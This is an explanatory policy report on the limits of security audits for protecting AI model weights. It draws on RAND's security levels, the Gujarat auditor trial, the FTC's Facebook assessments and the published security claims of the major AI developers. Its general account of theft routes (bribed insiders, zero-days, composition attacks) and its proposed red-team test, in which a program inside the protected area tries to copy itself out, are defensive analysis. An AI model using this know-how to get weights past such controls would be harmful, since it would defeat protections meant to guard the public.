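The intruders who breached LastPass, a password manager company, began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. RAND notes that a fix had been available for more than two years. An auditor could have found that every company laptop was fully patched without learning that this computer existed.

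RAND warns that in most cases a weakness to just one of the 38 kinds of attack it lists can compromise an organization. But RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the model weights, even if more steps remained. A theft usually takes several such steps, and the defender can stop it by blocking any one of them. CISA's red team controlled part of a federal agency's network but could not reach the rest until it stole a working login.

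Suppose a thief must pass four barriers, each of which stops half of all attempts. If the barriers work independently, about 6 percent of attempts get through (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). If one administrator's account controls all four, a thief who takes over that account passes them all, and the figure could be close to 50 percent. An auditor who confirms that all four barriers are present does not learn which figure is closer to the truth.

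### Safeguards that fail in combination

RAND gives the example of permission to run a program that returns one model weight on request. Each request reveals almost nothing, but an engineer who runs the program enough times can copy the whole model. An auditor who checked each request against the access rules would find no violation.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the same problem inside AI chips, where an attacker could extract data by combining operations that are each authorized. They call these "composition attacks" and report that current chips lack mechanisms to prevent them. One possible remedy is to allow only programs verified to be safe both alone and together, though this would complicate the developer's own work.

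The 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud also depended on a combination, since the stolen consumer key gave access to government mail only because of a separate software flaw. An auditor can look for such interactions, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of controls. The 410 controls in FedRAMP's High baseline make 83,845 pairs. Most of these pairs don't interact, so a good examiner would trace the likely routes to the weights instead, which is closer to what a red team does.

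### What a state can bring

RAND asked experts to estimate the chance that a single operation could carry out each kind of attack. The table gives four of the results for the three most capable categories of attacker.

| Attack | Criminal syndicate or insider (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe an employee or otherwise win their cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
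| Extort an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Get an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Find a less secure copy of sensitive data | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

The experts assumed an average technology company with only basic security, so the figures for a leading AI developer should be lower. The figures are also rough averages of opinions that differed widely, especially about spies and states. Still, the third row shows that getting an agent hired was probably beyond criminals but within reach of a state.

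Auditors can examine the defenses against such attacks. For example, they can confirm that a company screens new employees and watches for suspicious behavior, but they cannot confirm that the screening would expose a trained agent with a prepared history. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, followed by interviews for the most sensitive jobs. They acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need the government's help.

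Unknown software flaws, called zero-days, are even harder to audit for, because an auditor can check that a company installs fixes promptly, but these flaws have no fix yet. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the internet's traffic. Before each report, an auditor could have truthfully recorded that a company was running the latest version, even though that version contained the flaw.

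Good security practice can help the intruder in a supply-chain attack. SolarWinds customers who installed the infected updates promptly, as an auditor would want, let the hackers in sooner.

### Herley's argument

Even perfect auditors would face the logical problem that Herley (2016) describes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A break-in can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the successful attack may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That does not prove the password safe, and no number of further years without a break-in would disprove a warning that someone will eventually guess it.

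Someone who claims that a safeguard, such as two-step login, is sufficient to prevent break-ins is claiming that no system with it will ever be broken into. A single break-in at a company with two-step login refutes that. Someone who claims that the safeguard is necessary is claiming that every system without it will eventually be broken into. Nobody can refute this by observation, because they would have to establish that some system without two-step login will never be broken into.

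A company can never know that it is secure, so standards bodies set goals that an examiner can observe and that the company can know it has met. The auditor checks whether the company meets these goals but doesn't test whether meeting them keeps attackers out. An attacker can still get in with a method that the standards body did not consider, and the body then usually adds another goal.

Herley calls this a ratchet, because new attacks give people reason to add safeguards to the list, but no observation can give them reason to remove one. The lists therefore grow, and the people who write them have no good way to rank the items. RAND's interviews fit this pattern, since its experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each security level than about which ones contributed most to security. An auditor who gives every item on a long list equal attention may spend little time on the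 few that would stop a state attacker.

Evidence about security is still worth having, even though Herley's point, taken literally, applies to everything, including bank vaults. A regulator needs to know how likely a particular kind of attacker is to succeed over the next year or so, and evidence can help estimate that without proving that a developer will never lose its weights. Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a claim would count as wrong. For example, a test could refute the claim that ten experienced testers with an engineer's login will not get the weights out in six months. Google DeepMind's phrase "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" is much harder to refute.

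Theft of weights can also go unnoticed. Herley assumes that people recognize a bad outcome, and notes that otherwise no claim about outcomes can be tested. Bank customers notice when money leaves their accounts, but a developer whose weights a foreign service has copied may go on believing that its safeguards are sufficient, with nothing to correct that belief. This is a strong reason to value logs and monitoring, which have some chance of exposing a false claim of security.

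Even a mathematical proof of security depends on assumptions about what an attacker can do. The developers of seL4, a small core for operating systems, proved that information could move within it only as its security policy allowed. Five years later, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, researchers discovered Spectre, a processor flaw that let information leak in violation of the proved property. The proof had covered the software but not the processor it ran on. A later version of the survey, *Guarantees in Security* (2024), concludes that security claims should develop as scientific theories do, by being revised when counterexamples are found.

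### An illustrative calculation

A passed audit is still some evidence of resistance, and its weight depends on how often developers with inadequate defenses would also pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 developers could resist a state attacker and that all 100 would pass any check.

| Evidence about a developer | Resistant developers that would show it | Other developers that would show it | Chance that a developer showing it is resistant |
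|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed a compliance audit (95% of the others also pass) | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |
| Survived a red-team test (40% of the others also survive) | 100 | 360 | About 22% |

Suppose a developer has a chance *p* of being able to resist a state attacker before the audit, and a share *q* of developers that can't resist one pass anyway. If every developer that can resist passes, the chance after a pass is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

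Passing the compliance audit barely raises the chance that a developer can resist a state attacker, because nearly every developer passes. Ten passes in a row would raise the chance only to about 16 percent, even if each audit were an independent test. In practice, the auditors would probably check much the same list each year. Passing the red-team test more than doubles the chance but still leaves it well below 50 percent. For a single test to raise it to 50 percent, no more than about 11 percent of non-resistant developers could pass.

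The prior probability that the developer can resist a state attacker matters at least as much. Surviving the red team would raise a prior of 50 percent to 71 percent, but a prior of 1 percent to only about 2.5 percent. Even 1 percent may be too high for the most capable states, since RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024.

The calculation may overstate how much a pass shows, because a well-defended company might fail the audit for poor paperwork or for replacing a standard control with something better. If 95 percent of resistant developers passed the compliance audit, the same share as the rest, a pass would provide no evidence of resistance.

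The same calculation applies to a clean record. Suppose states have stolen weights from half of the 900 non-resistant developers and the public has learned of one theft in ten. Then 45 of the 900 have a known theft and 855 have a clean record, the same number that passed the compliance audit. A clean record would therefore also raise the chance of resistance only from 10 to 10.5 percent.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers and state attackers. But a passed audit is strong evidence of resistance only if few vulnerable companies would pass it, and the cases of Microsoft and the defended banks make that hard to believe.

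### What audits can still contribute

The best argument for audits is that they catch neglect, which states exploit too. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 post, lists three lapses at Anthropic that spring. An unauthorized group reached the company's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the model early, and the company mistakenly exposed the source code of its Claude Code program. Exploiting these lapses didn't require a state's resources, and a careful auditor might have noticed the contractor's access or the faulty configuration.

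Fixing the problems an audit finds forces a state to use something more expensive, such as a zero-day or a recruited employee, and to accept more risk of being caught. Because this protection comes from the repairs, an audit can be worth its cost even when a pass barely changes anyone's estimate of how well the company would resist a state attacker.

A failed audit is also much more informative than a passed one. In the calculation, 45 developers fail the compliance audit and none of them is resistant. Real failures are less conclusive because some are trivial, but a developer without two-step login on the accounts that can access its model weights is very unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service. Audits are therefore useful for ruling companies out if outsiders hear about the failures, but companies usually publicize only the passes.

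An examiner can verify some properties that matter directly to a state attacker, such as the number of people with access to the weights. At SL3, RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number with access fell to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or unrealistic.

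Another safeguard is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce this limit on the areas that hold the weights, so that it works even if every other safeguard fails and nobody notices the thief. For SL4, RAND suggests a cap of perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year across all connections. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to copy the weights. But a thief could store each weight less precisely or take only the most useful parts, so RAND advises assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the full size. That would shorten the theft to two years or less unless the developer lowered the cap to match.

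An examiner can measure such a cap without guessing the attacker's skill, so it is far better evidence than a policy against copying weights. But the examiner has to find every way the weights could leave, including from a second copy on another server or on a disk in someone's bag. Isolation has the same weakness. RAND's examples include the US-Israeli Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program, in which a recruited mole reportedly helped get malicious software into an isolated facility.

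### What SL4 and SL5 require

RAND's two highest levels rely heavily on physical limits of this kind. The table gives a selection of the measures that each level adds.

| | SL4: most standard state operations | SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of the weights | Separate hardware with a few tightly managed connections | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that can run the model but cannot release its weights |
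| Data allowed out | A hardware cap, perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, including disks and documents |
| Physical access | Guards and electronic systems on every route in; no phones or laptops nearby | Several armed guards; nobody works alone; frequent inspections for hidden devices |
| Independent layers of defense | Four | Eight |
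| Security staff | About 100, at least ten with direct experience of state-level attackers | A dedicated team that hunts for unknown flaws |
| Outside standard to match | FedRAMP High | Protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive US secrets |

Under RAND's SL4, a security layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. SL4 also gives the security team a veto over products and working practices, and calls for vetting investors who might put pressure on the company. Controls equivalent to FedRAMP High are only one item on SL4's long list, and RAND does not require the authorization itself.

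In 2024 RAND thought that no one could use standard products and practices to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach SL5. Even for SL4, standard cloud services probably could not provide the required isolation, and chips that keep weights encrypted until the moment of use were not yet ready for production.

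Two years later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, with some measures from SL4. For example, it reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data through its network, whereas SL4 requires the limit to be built into the hardware. An intruder who took control of the network equipment might be able to raise a network limit, but a cable with a fixed capacity would still restrict how much data could leave. An audit that checks only whether outgoing data is limited could pass either system.

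Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Their draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as shielded buildings and chips with new security features. It supplements SP 800-53, the catalog behind FedRAMP, so auditors could check much of it in a familiar way. The draft leaves large questions open, including whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centers against a state. If not, developers may have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several locations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach the level.

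### Who could test such defenses

RAND also sets high requirements for testing. From SL3 upward, testers should receive the system's design, its code and an employee's login. They should attack each independent layer separately, and the company should treat the failure of any layer as a failure of its security, even if the other layers would have stopped a real thief. At SL4, the outside team must also have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

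RAND also wants tests that start from the weights. Testers place a program inside the protected area that repeatedly tries to copy itself to the internet, and a human team starts at the server holding the weights and looks for ways to get data out. Because the testers start inside, they do not need a zero-day or a bribed engineer, so the legal and financial limits on ordinary red teams matter less. If only 10 percent of non-resistant developers could pass such a test, a pass would raise the calculated chance that a developer is resistant from 10 percent to about 53 percent. But these tests cover only the storage that the company shows to the testers.

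Few people outside government have the experience RAND describes, although some have left intelligence agencies for private firms. The agencies know the most about how rival services work and can use secret tools, but doing so in a test would risk exposing them.

The current plans don't settle who would give the final approval. RAND wants SL5 developers to match the protection of top-secret information but says government accreditation is unnecessary. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the government's rules for secure buildings and name the company's own chief security officer or site manager as the accrediting authority. A developer could then build to one of the strictest physical standards and approve the result itself.

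### How long a finding lasts

Even a thorough test covers a system only as it was on the test dates. Some findings go out of date because staff leave or engineers change the software. Others go out of date when somebody discovers a new attack, even if the company has changed nothing.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". If an auditor recorded in November that a company encrypted its weights with an approved method, that finding would still be correct after the announcement, but the encryption may protect the weights less well than everyone believed. Because the companies have not named the affected methods, readers of past audit reports cannot tell which findings to doubt.

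The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. But the companies treated the matter as urgent. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that both had brought forward their move to the new standards "from several years out". Three days before the announcement, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other large technology companies had backed the government's call for everyone to move faster.

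Attack methods can change within months of an audit. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. An ISO 27001 certificate issued that month would by default remain valid until 2029.

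The discovery also exposes a limit in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The standard requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between sites, so that a mistake by one supplier does not expose the traffic. If both devices use the same mathematical method, a flaw in that method could defeat them together. Nobody outside the companies and the governments they have briefed can yet say whether the new weaknesses affect such devices. If they do, an attacker might be able to decrypt traffic recorded earlier, although stolen weights lose much of their value as newer models overtake them.

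Standards also go out of date. RAND's 2024 list for SL3 gives companies seven days to install critical updates on production systems. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that takes the full seven days could pass an audit against RAND's list and still be exposed for most of a week.

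Examiners could make their findings more useful by stating the assumptions behind each one, such as the encryption method, the speed of attackers or the size of the model. Readers could then tell when a finding no longer held without waiting for the next audit. Assumptions about physical limits should hold longer than most, since a new mathematical discovery does not increase the amount of data a cable can carry. But both RAND and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an output cap works only while the weights are very large, so a developer that trained a dangerous model small enough to be stolen despite the cap would need another defense.

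## Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat pollution experiment

Even a careful and honest auditor can miss a state attacker's route to the weights. An auditor who depends on the client for next year's fee also has a reason not to look very hard. Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Delve's clients did. The best evidence on the effects of changing that arrangement comes from factories in western India.

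### How the factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat concluded that government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. It ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory hired its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the state pollution board.

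On paper the scheme was strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A factory that filed no audit risked closure.

The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking the required measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. The pollution board considered the reports unreliable and gave them only a cursory review.

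### What the trial changed

With the board's cooperation, the researchers ran a randomized trial of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 233 moved to a reformed system and 240 stayed with the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
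| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats |

The experiment depended on the repeat visits, called back-checks, in which engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also visited a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution under both systems.

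### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but the figure was 56 percent in the back-checks. For soot and dust in chimney smoke, auditors placed 73 percent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19 percent. Careless measurement would have scattered the readings on both sides of the limit, so this pattern is hard to explain innocently. On average, auditors understated pollution by 0.3 standard deviations.

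Under the reformed system, the gap fell by roughly 80 percent, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put more factories just below the limit than the engineers did. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the reformed system.

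Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

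The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties, since factories responded to honest reports when they expected the board to act on them. A factory at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or a utility cutoff over 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for one slightly above the limit.

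### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial did not measure how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have achieved alone. They had too few factories to test each reform separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. An auditor could accept higher pay without working harder if nobody checked the results. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if factories could still reward a lenient auditor with more business. A randomly assigned auditor would still skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them.

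Accuracy pay started a year after the other reforms, which provides partial evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else might have changed that season. Back-checks may also matter on their own, since auditors who had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old system became more accurate at other factories under that system.

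Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written it into national rules, but these leave auditors' fees to later guidelines, and another clause still mentions audits that the factory's owner assigns. If the researchers are right that the parts of the reform depend on each other, random assignment without a fair fixed fee and back-checks may achieve much less than the trial did.

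### The Facebook assessments

Changing who pays the auditor would not help much if the audit examines the wrong thing. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer privacy rules, ordered Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years. Officials described these assessments as audits that would hold the company to its promises.

*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains why these audits fell short. Facebook, like Google under a similar order, chose an examination that starts from management's own assertions. Gray infers that it was probably a SOC 2, and quotes a security specialist who compared a similar scheme to letting a high jumper design the bar. Facebook (2018) told the FTC that nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, defined its program. Google's assessor checked seven points,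 including that the company had a written privacy program and employees assigned to it.

Between 2014 and 2016, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica improperly collected data on what Facebook later estimated to be as many as 87 million users. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for that period and found them "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to a redacted copy of the assessment reviewed by the privacy group EPIC (2018). The scandal became public in March 2018. In June 2019, while the FTC was investigating, PwC told Facebook that it could not complete its next assessment but would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

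The public record doesn't show that PwC slanted its findings, and its 2017 opinion may have been accurate about the 61 controls. An assessor that the FTC picked at random and paid from a central fund might have signed the same opinion if it had started from the same nine assertions.

The FTC later changed what the assessor had to report, but the company still paid for the assessment. The agency's 2020 order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, required an assessor that it approved and a report that identified "any gaps or weaknesses", as described in Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021). Facebook, now Meta, hired the consulting firm Protiviti. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) reported that Protiviti called the program's framework appropriately comprehensive but found significant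 gaps. In 2023 the FTC cited these gaps when it accused the company of violating the order (Appel, 2023). Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that the report covered only the program's first six months and that such findings were to be expected.

So an assessor paid by the company can deliver unwelcome findings when a regulator decides what to assess and reads the report. But this is only one case, and Protiviti was a new firm working after a scandal, when a clean report would have attracted suspicion.

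One lapse in the FTC's later case would have been easy for an assessor to miss. In April 2018 Facebook introduced a feature to stop apps from receiving a user's data after 90 days without use, but a coding mistake meant some apps could still get it. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* records that a Facebook engineer found the mistake in June 2020. An assessor who only asked whether the company had an expiry feature would have missed the mistake, because finding it required requesting data as an expired app.

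### What carries over to AI security

The Gujarat result is a reason to be more suspicious of audits that the client pays for, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. But several features of the trial would be hard to reproduce with AI developers.

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in 2010, 34 audit firms. Only about half a dozen companies train the most capable AI models in the United States and Britain, which makes it hard for a specialist auditor to be independent of any one of them. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. If one specialist firm audited six developers for equal fees and had no other work, each would supply about 17 percent. If two such firms each audited three developers, each client would supply a third. A large accounting firm could easily stay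 under the limit because of its other clients, but it would probably know less about AI clusters.

Qualified people are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organizations employ only a few hundred people to assess the most capable AI systems, mostly for safety rather than security. Conventional security auditors are plentiful, but few have examined protections for model weights. Many AI experts also own shares in the developers. Auditors need a developer's cooperation to see its future systems, so they may hesitate to offend it even when someone else pays them.

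Secrecy removes another pressure on auditors to do good work, because customers can't compare reports they never see, and security reports need more redaction than most. Even the number of documents reviewed and people interviewed was blacked out in Protiviti's 230-page report on Facebook, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. A regulator would have to judge the auditor on the public's behalf. Gray suggests having FTC assessors report directly to the agency, and points to an earlier settlement that gave FTC staff access to an auditor's working papers.

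The biggest difference is that security can't be fully measured with instruments. In Gujarat, an engineer could put an instrument in the same pipe and compare the reading with the auditor's. A second examiner of an AI developer could count again the accounts that can read the weights, or measure how fast data can leave the building. Those figures are worth rechecking, and an auditor who invented them would be caught. But no instrument measures how likely a foreign intelligence service is to succeed, so two honest auditors could disagree about that.

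### Remedies in a market of six clients

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors without relying directly on the client, including industry levies, funds run by regulators, and insurers. They recommend none in particular because there is so little evidence. The table compares the main proposals, including some that leave payment unchanged.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it would need with about six clients |
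|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | Developers shop for a lenient auditor | Several vetted firms with no stake in the developer |
| Levy on the industry | Auditors fear losing a client's fee | A law that fixes each developer's share, and an outside body to hold the money |
| Auditor liability | Auditors do careless work | Thefts that come to light, and auditors able to pay damages |
| Rotation | Auditors grow close to a client | Enough firms that a departing auditor does not expect to return soon |
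| Re-audit of a sample | Auditors invent or skip findings | A second trusted team with the same access |

Rotation looks the weakest. Auditors in Gujarat understated pollution despite a three-year limit, presumably because a lenient firm that lost one client could attract another. With six developers and three qualified auditors, each firm would soon be back with a former client. Each new auditor would also have to learn a complicated system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a lot of effort.

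Auditors are usually far poorer than the developers they audit, so an auditor liable for the full cost of a stolen model might refuse the riskiest clients, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as it doesn't leave both the auditor and the developer free of responsibility. Liability also has no effect when a theft goes unnoticed, because nobody knows to sue. Having insurers pay auditors would also be an imperfect solution, because insurers lose money only on thefts that someone discovers.

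Funding audits through a levy and having a regulator assign the auditors comes closest to the Gujarat design. The small number of developers makes this easier to run, since the regulator would need to set only six fees and assign six auditors. The regulator would have to let a developer object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, such as shares in a rival, without giving the developer a general veto.

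The regulator would still need to check the auditors' work. If it gave each company a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, matching the rate in Gujarat, there would be about a 26 percent chance each year that it rechecked none of the six companies (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). It would do better to recheck part of every audit.

The regulator could also plant faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute in Gujarat, but planting faults may suit AI security better because it doesn't require an instrument to measure security. A few managers at the developer could help the regulator hide a large file of random numbers, labeled as model weights, on a neglected server. An auditor who didn't report the file would probably have missed a real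 stray copy of the weights too.

Suppose a good auditor finds 80 percent of such faults, a poor one finds 20 percent, and the regulator plants four. The good auditor would find at least three about 82 percent of the time, and the poor one about 3 percent. That difference would be large enough to base part of an auditor's fee on, as Gujarat did with accuracy, but it would reward auditors only for finding the kinds of weakness the regulator had thought to plant.

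## What AI developers say about their security, and who has checked

An auditor needs a claim to test, and AI developers differ widely in how much they say about their security. Anthropic has published the most detail about which thieves it expects to stop and which it does not, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less. Outsiders have examined some of these companies' practices, but mostly ones other than the protection of model weights.

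### Anthropic's ASL-3 statement

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that one set of these protections makes a model harder to misuse and the other makes its weights harder to steal. The company adopted both as a precaution, without having determined that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need either. Anthropic described the level as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers".

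ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but SL3 covers insiders with real access, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, the ones who matter most. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety rules. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved.

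Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This includes a disgruntled engineer with no training in espionage.

The exclusion is defensible, because people who work with the weights every day are very hard to stop, and a company that admits this is more useful to outsiders than one that promises to stop everyone. But Anthropic called the revision minor, and it narrowed the standard about a week before announcing that it had put the standard into effect. A company that writes its own standard can always narrow it, whereas a Pentagon supplier that fails to meet one of its 110 requirements cannot delete that requirement.

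Anthropic also judged its own compliance. Under the 2025 policy, it was to assess whether its weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers" and could go ahead with the release if it decided they were. The policy also included plans for independent checks of the company's threat models, a sample-based audit of its controls, and attacks by expert red teams. These plans are good and go beyond a SOC 2, but the findings were to go to Anthropic's management, so the public would learn that the company was satisfied but not how far the testers got.

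### From required controls to risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It kept the ASL-3 name and said the standard had proved feasible to implement. It dropped the lists of required controls, which it had come to consider "overly rigid".

The rewrite makes an auditor's job harder, because the stated aim is now that weights be highly protected against most attackers, and checking that requires judging how well they would resist an attack. More therefore depends on the judgment of the assessor, which for now is mainly Anthropic.

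The rewritten policy calls for regular risk reports. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic says ASL-3 does not cover three kinds of attacker: state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources that can build new zero-day attacks, and sophisticated insiders. It writes that stopping nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

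The February report also lists ten controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and staff laptops run only company-approved software. Administrators with special privileges on the cloud systems must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved networks, so a thief could not use a stolen login from their own computer. An examiner could confirm that each of these controls exists and operates.

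Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3, which it called non-binding, listed more measures than the 2026 report. They included fake model weights as bait for intruders, sweeps for hidden listening devices, and outside red teams that would act as corrupt insiders or attack through suppliers. None of these is among the ten measures in the 2026 report, which covers only "notable" controls, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic dropped them or left them out of the report.

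Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, the company again put nation-state attackers with new zero-day exploits out of scope, and added that no frontier developer is currently secure against them. Anthropic's account of its own defenses is credible because it is unflattering, but its claim about its rivals is an informed guess, since it has presumably not inspected their systems.

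Anthropic expects the problem to get worse. It is renting new computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and it thinks its models are improving faster than anyone's defenses. It also says that as it vets customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate from their answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The August report also lists ten controls, but in the published version Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. Anthropic has a good reason to hide these details from attackers, but the omissions probably make the defenses look stronger than they are.

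### The other four developers

Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that all five companies have been publishing or updating fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approach.

| Company and document | Attackers it undertakes to stop | Attackers it excludes | RAND level |
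|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, risk report, February 2026 | Most non-state attackers, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | States that target it, about ten groups with similar means, sophisticated insiders | None in its definition of ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Describes types of control instead of ranking attackers | None listed | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Those matching the RAND level | Those above the level, by implication | SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do |
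| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Hackers in general | None listed | None |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A motivated non-state attacker | States, by implication | None |

Google DeepMind is the only developer that ties its security promises to RAND's scale. It promises SL2 for models that could, for instance, give significant help to someone building a biological weapon. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 protects against little more than individual professional hackers, which is weak protection for a model that might help to kill many people. Google's actual defenses are probably much better than SL2, since it rebuilt its login systems after the 2009 attack, but DeepMind has not promised more. It presents these levels as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether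 it adopts them may depend on what other companies do.

xAI makes the boldest claim. It wrote in 2025 that it had already put in place security sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. Many criminal syndicates are motivated non-state attackers, so this amounts to a claim to be at least partway to SL3, and xAI offered much less detail than Anthropic to support it.

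Meta promised that, for its most dangerous models, it would limit access to a small number of experts and protect against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Nearly any level of security could satisfy that wording, because Meta decides what is practicable. For much of its history, Meta had little need to protect the weights of its best-known models, because it released them for anyone to download.

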